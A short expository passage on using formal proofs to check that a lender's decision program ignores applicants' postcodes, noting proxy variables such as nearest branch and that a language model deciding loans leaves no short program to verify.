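A lender could use this method to answer part of the loan applicant's question. If an ordinary program makes the decision, its specification could require that any two applicants who differ only in postcode get the same answer. A proof would cover every possible applicant, which testing the program on examples can't do. But the program could use the applicant's nearest bank branch as a stand-in for the postcode, and a person would have to notice that the specification allows this. If a language model reads the application and makes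 the decision, there is no short program to prove anything about. The lender could remove the postcode from what the model reads, but would still have no formal statement of what makes a lending decision sound.
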